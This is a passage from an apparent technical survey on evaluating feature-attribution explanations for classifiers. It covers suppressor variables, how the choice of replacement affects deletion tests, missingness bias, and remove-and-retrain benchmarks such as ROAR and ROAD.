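Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2, and always answering "rising" achieves 1 + 0. The same limit applies to other questions about nearby behaviour, such as whether the output responds to a feature at all. But the limit is for the worst case, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong half the time on the networks people actually train.

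Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution methods to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain derivatives and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weak evidence about larger patches.

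The most direct solution, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can change a model's output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such a response over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this guarantee is practical only for narrow questions.

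### Restricting the class of models

Another solution is to use simpler models. For linear models, all the common methods correctly describe how the output responds to each feature. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, investigate how simple a model has to be for an explanation to help. They start with all the models a user considers possible, keep those that make the observed prediction, and then keep only those that would also receive the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step can narrow down the possible predictions for a finite random sample of other inputs.

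| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | All differentiable functions | Functions whose derivatives are bounded and can't change too quickly |
| SHAP values | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| If-then rule with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| If-then rule without exceptions | – | Decision trees of any depth |

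An input's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that input. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such an input, and a deep enough tree can predict anything for inputs that share none. The same is true when SHAP values are given for any finite number of inputs.

A rule without exceptions is informative because it fixes the label for a whole region of inputs, much like a sufficient set. This gives the logical approach an advantage over SHAP for models that may be arbitrarily complex.

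Günther and colleagues prove these results for tabular data. They consider being informative a minimum requirement, because an explanation can rule out some predictions without being useful. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

### Features that carry no information about the class

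A model may also need a feature that is useless on its own. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work through an example that Stefan Haufe and others introduced in 2014. The class z is either 1 or −1, and there are two features:

x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = noise.

The noise has the same distribution in both classes, so x₂ carries no information about z. The feature x₁ carries information about z, but the noise can hide it. The best classifier uses x₁ − x₂, which equals z, so the classifier is always right. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress the noise in x₁.

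| Class | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Score with x₂ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

When the class is 1 and the noise is −2, x₁ contributes −1 to the score and x₂ contributes 2. All the support for the predicted class comes from x₂, and removing it changes the label. The attribution and the removal test agree, and both describe the model correctly, but x₂ carries no information about the class.

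Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need a patient's age to interpret a reading. A doctor who sees age among the top features could wrongly conclude that age is related to the disease. In photographs, lighting, weather or a watermark that overlaps the object can act as a suppressor, as Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature salience*.

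Wilming and colleagues also analyse a more general version in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. Derivatives, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to the suppressor. A simple deletion test does too, so attribution methods score higher on it when they assign importance to the suppressor. Considering only the top-ranked features doesn't avoid this, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

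Some methods avoid this by using the statistics of the data. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the output equals z, which is unrelated to the noise, so x₂ gets a score of 0. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically related to the class, and many popular methods performed poorly by that standard.

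The example also raises the question of what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Increasing the noise by 1 raises both features by 1 and leaves the score unchanged, but increasing only x₂ by 1 lowers the score by 1. Removal tests change x₂ alone, so they measure the model's dependence on x₂ but not its insensitivity to the noise.

### Confidence in pixels that mean nothing to people

Models can also rely on features that are informative but look meaningless to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They masked each image one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its predicted class, until only 5% of the pixels remained.

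A network called ResNet18 classified these remnants with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the full images, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the remnants. When it was given a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was about 10%, no better than chance. Four people who looked at remnants of 100 images classified 19.2% of them correctly.

The pixels that were enough for one network to classify an image were rarely enough for another. Given only the first network's pixels, a second ResNet18, trained from a different random starting point, was 25.8% accurate. Two other types of network got 29.2% and 27.5%. This evidence doesn't depend on SHAP, and it supports the argument that models that predict similar labels rely on different features.

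On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the pixels that were enough for a classifier to make its prediction often lay outside the object. For a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. Carter and colleagues concluded that such pixels are real statistical signals in the data. New networks trained only on the pixels kept from CIFAR-10 images did almost as well on the pixels kept from unseen images as ordinary networks did on full images.

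That result has another possible explanation. The original network selected the pixels to preserve its prediction, so the pattern of selected pixels may have revealed the class. The masked images were also very different from normal photographs, so the network may have relied on other pixels in the full image, even though the selected ones were enough when everything else was blank.

### Features the model uses and features that are informative

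The suppressor example is less of a problem for attribution if one distinguishes the features the model's output depends on from the features that carry information about the class. In the example, the output depends on both features, but only x₁ carries information about the class. An attribution that credits x₂ therefore describes the model correctly but is misleading about the data.

The distinction matters when people act on an explanation. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may use sex as evidence of how well someone will perform, or to cancel out the effect of sex on another feature. A non-zero attribution is compatible with both. To tell which, a regulator also needs to know how sex, the other features and job performance are related in the data. A developer who only wants to delete unused inputs doesn't need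 this information, because the model uses the attribute in either case.

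## Whether deleting a feature removes only that feature

Most classifiers can't treat a feature as unknown, so an experimenter who deletes one has to put something in its place. The toy classifier needs a number for whiskers, and 0 means that the animal has none. In an image, every pixel has to have some colour. The replacement may therefore cause a fall in the score that the experimenter attributes to the loss of the feature.

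Suppose half the animals in a photo collection have visible whiskers, but 90% of those with fur and a collar do. For the full toy input the cat probability is 0.73, and how far it falls depends on what replaces the whiskers:

| Replacement for whiskers | Cat probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| The average value, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Draws from all the animals | 0.50 | 0.23 |
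| Draws from the animals with fur and a collar | 0.68 | 0.05 |

For the same classifier and the same animal, the result depends on how the whiskers are deleted. Setting whiskers to 0 measures the effect of having no whiskers, and it changes the label to "dog". Replacing the whiskers value with one drawn from similar animals measures how much the whiskers add to what the fur and collar already suggest, which is very little.

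### What each replacement assumes

| Replacement | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | Zero means that nothing is there | Black is also a colour, and a black patch has edges |
| Grey or an average | A typical value carries no evidence | The outline of the object remains |
| Blur | The model needs fine detail | Large shapes and colours remain |
| Random noise | Meaningless patterns have no effect | Unusual patterns can change the label |
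| Draws from the data | The feature varies independently of the others | The draws create impossible combinations |
| Generated content | The generator removes the feature and adds no other evidence | The generator puts the feature back or invents something |

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, compared several ways of removing a feature by removing only the bird from 1,000 bird photographs and checking whether a classifier still identified it. The classifier was right for 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after greying out, 8.9% after inpainting (a generative model fills the gap with plausible background) and 4.4% after adding noise. Even when they blurred entire images from a wider collection, the average probability of the correct class was 0.32, far above the 0.001 expected from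 guessing among 1,000 classes.

Low accuracy doesn't prove that a replacement is clean, because a strange replacement also lowers accuracy. The noise left a visible bird-shaped outline but lowered accuracy the most. In another example, a grey patch over part of a freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39. Greying out the background while leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003, so the drop alone would suggest that the background matters more than the car.

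*Trustworthy Machine Learning* says researchers haven't agreed on the best way to erase information, and suggests inpainting and blurring as good candidates. The bird experiment supports inpainting but not blurring. However, when Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and used the inpainting generator to fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. The generator had learned to complete backgrounds around a gap, so it suited tests that delete an object better than tests that keep only the object.

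More realistic replacements also don't always give better attributions. Integrated Gradients usually compares an image with an all-black one, so pixels that are already black get no credit, however important they are. Several recent methods use generative models to find a better reference image and a more realistic path from it to the input. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) found in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that using random noise as the reference, with a straight path, matched or outperformed two such methods on three image datasets. Swapping the generated references between images even improved the deletion scores. The study tested reference images rather than patches that fill in a deleted region, but its results are a good reason to compare any generator with simple noise before attributing better results to the generator's realism.

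The replacement value also affects which attribution methods do well on a deletion test. Suppose a loan score is 3 × income + savings, with both measured from their averages, and an applicant has an income of −1 and savings of 2. The derivatives correctly rank income first, because a small change in income has three times the effect of the same change in savings. But replacing income with its average raises the score by 3, while replacing savings lowers it by 2, so the test penalises the derivatives for ranking income first. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) found that derivatives did only marginally better than random scores on such tests, even for linear models, whose local behaviour derivatives describe exactly. Methods that compare the input with a baseline did best. They propose accounting for whether the replacement raised or lowered the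 feature.

### Inputs that the model has never seen

An input is out of distribution if it is unlike the model's training data. The usual objection to such inputs is that nobody can tell whether the score fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this objection too weak. They argue that, for one particular trained model, replacing the features is clearly what changed the prediction. A model that had learned to handle such inputs would be a different model.

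"The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations" calls explanations made by deleting features "socially misaligned" because they don't reflect what people expect them to, which is what the model learned from data. The data never taught the model how to respond to inputs as strange as those with features deleted, so its response depends largely on the random weights it started with and on its prior, meaning the preferences built into its design before training.

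They give the example of a model that learns the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, someone replaces the word with a mask token, a symbol that stands for a hidden word, and measures how much the probability drops. The comparison is always with the same lone mask, which never appeared in training. Suppose the model gives "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it gives the mask 0.90, "good" gets an importance of 0.05. A second model might give every real word the same probability as the first model does but give the mask 0.20, and then "good" gets an importance of 0.75.

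Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on masked inputs:

1. For each training text, make a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words.
2. Give the copy the same label as the original.
3. Train the model on both.

This lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised it on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

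They also compared five ways to remove words from ordinary models. Replacing the words with the mask token and stopping the network from attending to them did the least damage. Setting the words' internal representations to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token on one combination of model and dataset. Averaging over words suggested by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Training on masked inputs almost eliminated the differences between the other four methods, but averaging over suggested words took too much computation to use in training.

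Explanations often scored worse on models trained on masked inputs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, one search method found words whose removal lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in an ordinary model and 31.6 points in one of these models. Hase and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the ordinary model receiving inputs unlike its training data, which makes it easier to find a deletion that sends its confidence to 0 or 1. This is plausible, but a model trained on incomplete texts should also lose less confidence when words are missing, even if the explanations for the two models are equally good. Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that the training removes all influence of the model's random initial weights and the prior.

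*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports a similar remedy for the language model RoBERTa, which is to fine-tune it on masked texts. This didn't lower its performance on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked texts were no longer out of distribution. People can use this fine-tuned model for the task itself, so the explanation describes the model that makes the decisions.

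### Missingness bias in images

Black patches in a photograph can make a classifier favour particular classes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random patches covering half of each image. This shifted the predictions of the network ResNet-50 towards a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". For example, it labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", which the scattered black squares resemble. They call this effect missingness bias, and it occurred even when they removed the least relevant patches first.

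The bias made a standard deletion test useless for ResNet-50. Jain and colleagues removed the top patches according to random scores and to LIME scores for three networks: ResNet-50 itself, a copy trained from a different random start, and a different type of network. The label changed about equally often with all four sets of scores. The LIME scores also depended on the colour LIME used to hide patches. Across eight colours, the top patches overlapped only slightly more than randomly chosen patches would.

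Vision transformers offer a way around this because they can leave patches out. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer mostly kept its label or chose a related one, and its own LIME scores did best on the deletion test. The copy's scores came second, and the other two sets of scores had little effect. Training ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out also made its own scores stand out from the others. Leaving patches out avoids the choice of a colour, but the transformer still receives an incomplete image, so its prediction may differ from the one it would make if the hidden part were unknown.

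Missingness bias also affects the random deletion order that researchers use as a baseline. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that scattered random deletions can disturb a model more than orderly ones. A heatmap may therefore do worse than the random baseline because its deletions are less scattered, even if its ranking of the regions is no worse than chance.

### The dispute over language-model replacements

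For text, a language model can suggest words that fit the gap. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, presents a method of this kind as theoretically sound and easy to understand. The idea is to compare the original score with the average score over the suggested words, weighted by how likely each one is:

expected score without word i = Σ p(w | the other words) × f(text with w in place of word i), summed over candidate words w.

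Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, dispute that this improves explanations. An earlier team had found that a closely related method, input marginalization, did better than replacing words with a placeholder or zeros. But that team's deletion test also used the language model BERT to replace words. Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison with both kinds of test and added a method that deletes the word and closes the gap. On film reviews, where a lower score is better, they found:

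| Attribution method | Test that deletes words | Test that replaces words with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | 0.424 | 0.507 |
| Average over BERT's suggestions | 0.473 | 0.492 |

Each test favours the method that removes words the same way the test does. Four other evaluations, including agreement with words that people had highlighted, gave no evidence that replacing words with BERT's suggestions was better than deleting them.

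Pham and colleagues also identify a flaw that a better language model wouldn't fix. In "hot air balloons", BERT predicts "hot" from the rest of the text with a probability of 0.9997, so the replacement is almost always the original word and "hot" gets a score near zero. Its score stayed near zero even when they randomised the classifier's last layer. The score correctly reflects how little information the word adds to the rest of the text, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses the word.

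The disagreement is partly due to how much text is removed. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, so the resulting text needed little correction. LIME removes about half the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill these larger gaps, LIME did slightly but consistently better on tests that retrain the classifier, though it didn't match people's highlights any better.

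### Keeping altered inputs familiar

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, combine training on masked inputs with a limit on how much the test removes. They fine-tune a copy of the classifier on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β of the features. For an explanation that selects the top s of n features, the test then removes

min(α × s, β × n)

features, chosen at random from the top s, where α is the share of them that the experimenter would like to remove. If an image has 1,000 patches, the explanation selects 400, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the test removes 100 of the 400 instead of 200. The score is the average loss of accuracy. The fine-tuning doesn't depend on any explanation, so one copy can be used to evaluate them all.

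Zheng and colleagues checked whether the test ranks explanations correctly by adding increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation, so that they knew the right order in advance. The table gives the correlation between this order and each test's ranking for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. A correlation of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and −1 means it is reversed.

| Test | SmoothGrad Squared heatmaps | Grad-CAM heatmaps |
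|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For Grad-CAM, ordinary removal mostly ranked the noisier explanations higher. F-Fidelity's rankings were clearly better but still imperfect. On a set of film-review sentences, ordinary removal already ranked the explanations correctly.

The experiment assumes that the original explanation was good and that noise always makes it worse. The results also describe the fine-tuned copy, which may use different features from the original classifier. Hase and colleagues raised the same objection to an earlier method that used a separate model for evaluation.

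### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

Instead of changing the model, Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, published in August, examines how a feature's effect develops as the model sees more of the input. The method takes two versions of an input that differ in one factor, such as the same object on two backgrounds. Both start from the same uninformative image, and the experimenter reveals them in matching stages. At stage t, the response is the difference between the model's scores for the two versions:

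r(t) = q(x⁺(t)) − q(x⁻(t)).

The final difference, with both versions fully visible, is d. With a small threshold ε, DECAF sorts each response as follows:

- If |d| ≥ ε and r(t) has the same sign as d, |r(t)| counts as evidence.
- If |d| ≥ ε and r(t) has the opposite sign, |r(t)| counts as contradiction.
- If |d| < ε, |r(t)| counts as fragility, because the factor makes almost no difference in the end.

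Averaging over stages and inputs gives E, C and F, and the total response is exactly

E + C + F.

The order in which features are revealed can matter, as in the altered toy classifier, where either fur or whiskers alone gives a cat logit of 6. An animal with fur and whiskers and the same animal without fur both end up with a logit of 6, so d is 0.

| Order of reveal | Response after one feature | Response after both | Average |
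|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers, then fur | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur, then whiskers | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Changing the order raises the total response from 0 to 3, and all of the increase is fragility.

Lei You found a similar pattern in 72 image classifiers on ImageNet-9, a dataset that puts the same objects on different backgrounds. The study compared two ways of revealing each image, either blending gradually from a blurred version to the full one or uncovering it patch by patch. Both ended with the same image. Switching from blending to patches raised the total response by nearly 80%, contradiction by about 80%, and fragility more than fourfold, but barely changed evidence. Ranking the models by total response gave very different orders for the two methods, with correlations of only 0.17 and 0.26 for two types of background change. Ranking them by evidence gave correlations of 0.86 and 0.77.

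The components also matched behaviour that Lei You measured separately, such as whether a new background changed the label to the class associated with that background. Among cases with nearly equal total responses, the largest component matched an observed behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the total alone.

Fragility can have several causes, as Lei You acknowledges, so it doesn't measure how strange the inputs are. In the toy example, it comes from a substitute feature. DECAF's final difference, d, is what an ordinary removal test measures, so if a grey patch in one version disrupts the model's prediction, DECAF counts the resulting drop as the real effect. ImageNet-9 largely avoids this problem because it replaces one background with another.

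### Checking whether the test can detect an effect

When an attribution fails a removal test, the test itself may be flawed. Xie and Al-Moubayed addressed this possibility in their October 2026 study of SHAP on features inside GPT-2 Small. SHAP's ranking of these features correlated only weakly with the effect of changing each one, at 0.26 to 0.28 in their main comparison. Such a result could mean that SHAP ranks the features poorly, or that the experiment couldn't have detected a good ranking.

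To find out which, they used their pairs of edited sentences, known as minimal pairs, and checked three things in order:

1. Does the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" move in the expected direction? If not, the rest of the test means little.
2. Do the attribution scores pick out the internal features that the edit changed?
3. Do the scores match the effect of switching each of those features off?

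When the edit added a clause, the preference moved as expected in 70% of pairs, and SHAP identified the changed features fairly well. SHAP's scores for individual sentences had a correlation of 0.54 with the measured effects, so the test can detect an attribution that is at least partly faithful. When the edit deleted a word, SHAP could barely identify the changed features, and the correlation was only 0.25.

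Xie and Al-Moubayed used a fixed set of training sentences as SHAP's reference. Using the unedited sentence instead would have automatically made SHAP look good, because its scores would then be proportional to the changes. They also chose the unchanged features for comparison at random. Choosing them from the features with the highest SHAP scores would have made SHAP look bad.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (November 2026) tests a replacement for deletion in a similar way. It studies detectors that look for unusual events, such as crimes, in security footage. The method describes a video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, and removes part of the graph. A generative model then rebuilds the video's internal representation from a noisy version of the original, so no part of the representation is simply deleted. The method then measures how much worse the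 detector becomes at ranking unusual frames above normal ones.

| What the generator receives | Loss across six detectors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The complete graph | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| The graph without the chains of events that lead to outcomes | 4.23 to 6.78 |
| The graph without the same number of random items | −1.45 to 1.13 |

Rebuilding with the complete graph caused only a small loss, so the rebuilding isn't the cause. The random removals changed the representation about as much as removing the chains did, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference either.

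The researchers also trained a generator to make the versions with missing chains differ from the original. With this generator, random removals lowered the detectors' scores by 9.56 to 42.48 points, and removing the chains lowered them clearly more for only one of the six detectors. A generator trained to produce a contrast can therefore create the effect the test is supposed to measure. The main version doesn't train the generator with this objective, but it still uses a similar one to train the graph's numerical summary. Without that similar objective, removing the chains had no more effect than random removal. The chains also depend on which AI model described the training videos, since there was poor agreement between different models' accounts of which events led to which. The result is good evidence that the detectors respond to something specific in the rebuilt representation, but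 weaker evidence that they respond to the chain of events itself.

### Consequences for the four views

This problem most affects the view that the label is the class with the most support, because that view measures support by removing features. In the toy example, the apparent support from whiskers fell by nine-tenths when their value was replaced with draws from similar animals instead of 0. A single deletion curve can't show that the replacement was neutral.

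Comparing two classes cancels out the effect of the replacement only if it changes both logits equally. A grey patch that adds the same amount to the cat and dog logits leaves the margin between them unchanged, but black squares that raise the "crossword puzzle" logit more than the cat logit change the margin between those two. Tracking the margins over all the other classes at least reveals the problem, because the logit of an unrelated class rises relative to the rest.

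Strictly sufficient sets avoid missingness bias because they don't depend on any one replacement for the deleted features, but approximately sufficient sets do depend on the replacement. Shitole and colleagues blacked out the patches outside each set, so this bias could have made some sets look insufficient.

Two models can agree on every ordinary input but respond differently to a mask token, so the label alone isn't enough to predict the result of a deletion test. This supports the sceptical view. But the mask token may also make the models' attributions differ, even if both models use the same features on ordinary inputs. This weakens some of the sceptics' evidence, including Carter and colleagues' comparison of networks, which used images with 95% of the pixels missing.

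## Whether retraining the model makes removal tests fair

One drastic way to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar kinds of input is to delete features from the whole dataset and train a new model on the result. The replacement value appears in every training image, so the new model can learn to ignore it. If the new model is still less accurate than the original, the altered images probably contain less information about the class.

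### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, named this test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has five steps:

1. Train a classifier, and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-scored pixels, for example the top 10%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model of the same design from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
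4. Train four more models in the same way and average the five accuracies.
5. Do the same for larger shares of pixels, up to 90%.

The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution. Unlike a deletion curve, ROAR needs the true labels.

Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They compared attribution methods with two controls that use nothing from the model, random removal and an edge detector. These are some of the results for ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed:

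| How they chose the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| No removal | 76.7% |
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Derivatives | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using derivatives | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, using derivatives | 10.4% |

Derivatives, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a modified form of derivatives) all did worse than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well. Both compute derivatives for 15 noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of those derivatives and VarGrad takes their variance. The pattern was similar on the other two datasets.

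Without retraining, all the methods appeared to work, but so did random removal, which cut accuracy to 0.5%. Most of that drop must have occurred because the altered images were unlike those the model was trained on, since a retrained model could still classify 63.5% of them correctly.

Hooker and colleagues also made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the most important features had been removed first. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until informative features were removed.

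### When the data offer more than the model uses

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) that ROAR in effect tests whether an attribution finds every feature relevant to the task, but an attribution is supposed to find the features the model used. ROAR therefore assumes that the model used every feature relevant to the task.

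Suppose every cat in a photo collection has visible whiskers and no collar, while every dog has a collar and no visible whiskers. A model tells them apart by whiskers alone, and an attribution correctly ranks whiskers first. If the whiskers are removed from every picture and a new model is trained on the results, the new model can still get every picture right by using collars, in which case the correct attribution gets the worst possible ROAR score.

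Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that removing redundant features may not lower accuracy until all of them are gone. They measured accuracy at several levels of removal because they expected a sharp drop at that point.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) instead recomputes the attribution after each round of retraining. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model may rely on "great". Once a mask replaces that word, the retrained model has to rely on "liked", so a good attribution will rank "liked" first in the next round. This version, called Recursive ROAR, matched the ideal removal order on the artificial dataset with 16 features, and ordinary ROAR did worse.

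They then tested text classifiers on eight datasets and found no attribution method that was consistently best. On their scale, 0 means no better than random removal and 100 means that performance immediately falls to its level with every word masked. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Integrated Gradients scored 57 for the language model RoBERTa and −14 for an older type of network. Recursive ROAR solves the redundancy problem by computing new attributions after each retraining. After the first round, these attributions describe the retrained models, so the test moves further from the model that someone wanted to explain.

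### Class information in the shape of the mask

A retrained model can also learn from the pattern of missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a grey patch on the same side. The retrained model can use the patch's position to tell which side the object was on, so its accuracy doesn't fall.

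They separate the two sources of information with a formula. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left-hand side is the total information about the class in the altered image, which largely determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information from the remaining pixels once the mask is known, and the second is the information in the mask. The last term is the information the mask would add once the altered image is known. If every removed pixel has the same colour, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the image, so this term is zero and the total includes all of the mask's information.

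Rong and colleagues tested how much information a mask carries by training a network on masks alone, without any pixel values, for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full images. Some of the information in the masks may come from computing each attribution for one particular class.

The proposed solution, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask harder to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for direct neighbours and 1/12 for diagonal ones. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves for all their values together. It then adds a little noise so that a model can't detect the averaging. ROAD uses the original model without retraining it.

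Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test. The table gives the correlation between pairs of rankings, where 1 means that they are identical:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Averages of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Removing top or bottom pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Removing top or bottom pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
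| With or without retraining, top pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, bottom pixels first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, the order of removal and whether the model was retrained almost completely changed which methods ranked best. When they were replaced with averages of neighbouring pixels, retraining made little difference, and skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from about 78 minutes to 33 seconds.

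This is good evidence that mask shape had distorted earlier results, but tests with consistent results can still share a bias. Cai and colleagues also object that many attributions measure a feature's effect relative to a particular replacement, such as black pixels. A test that replaces the feature with something else measures a different effect.

### Blurring the attribution map

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) identifies a bias that affects both ROAR and ROAD. Its argument uses the data-processing inequality, which implies that processing a message can't add information about its source. Blurring an attribution map without using the model again therefore can't add information about the model, but the blurred map can still get a better ROAR score than the original.

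They prove this with an example that has two features, each the result of a coin toss. The true label is the first result. Suppose a poorly trained model uses only the second feature, and its attribution correctly ranks that feature highest. A new model trained without that feature still has 100% accuracy, so the attribution gets the worst score. Now suppose the attribution is processed to always rank the first feature highest, whatever the model does. A new model trained without the first feature is only as accurate as chance, so the processed attribution gets the best possible score even though it contains no information about the original model.

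On three image datasets, Song and colleagues blurred maps from various attribution methods and simple baselines, then removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Blurring lowered accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and 78 of 81 using ROAD, though some of the differences were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own method's maps improved their ROAR result.

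The improvement doesn't prove that the test is wrong, because blurring might remove noise and bring the ranking closer to the truth. Averaging several measurements also discards information but often gives a better estimate. Comparing two kinds of random removal is more convincing, because neither uses the model to choose pixels. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, removing half the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing a single random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%.

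A rectangle can hide a whole bird, while scattered gaps are easy to fill from the surrounding pixels. ROAD also fills gaps from their neighbours, which may be why it has the same bias. The ease of filling scattered gaps could also explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more widely spread pixels. Song and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the maps' smoothness alongside their scores.

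### Features with negative scores

ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first and those with negative scores last. Cai and colleagues argue that the retrained model can learn a lot about the class from features with negative scores.

They distinguish two kinds of evidence for a class y. Primary evidence S₁ and secondary evidence S₂ are separate sets of features such that

I(S₁; y) > I(S₂; y) ≫ 0 and I(S₂; y*) > I(S₂; y)

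for some other class y*. Both sets are informative about y, but the secondary evidence says more about y*. It can therefore get a negative score in an explanation of y.

In the toy classifier, whiskers are primary evidence for "cat". The collar can be secondary evidence for "cat", because some cats wear one but it is better evidence for "dog". Suppose a collection has 100 cats, 100 dogs and 100 fish, and 80 of the cats and all the dogs wear collars. ROAR removes the collar from the dog pictures because its score for "dog" is positive, but leaves it in the cat pictures because its score for the cat probability is negative.

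| | Cats with a collar | Dogs with a collar | Chance that an animal with a collar is a cat | Information about "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 80 | 100 | 44% | 0.06 bits |
| After removal | 80 | 0 | 100% | 0.60 bits |

The retrained model can learn that a collar means "cat". Cai and colleagues' first theorem is that secondary evidence, such as the collar, carries more information about y after removal than before.

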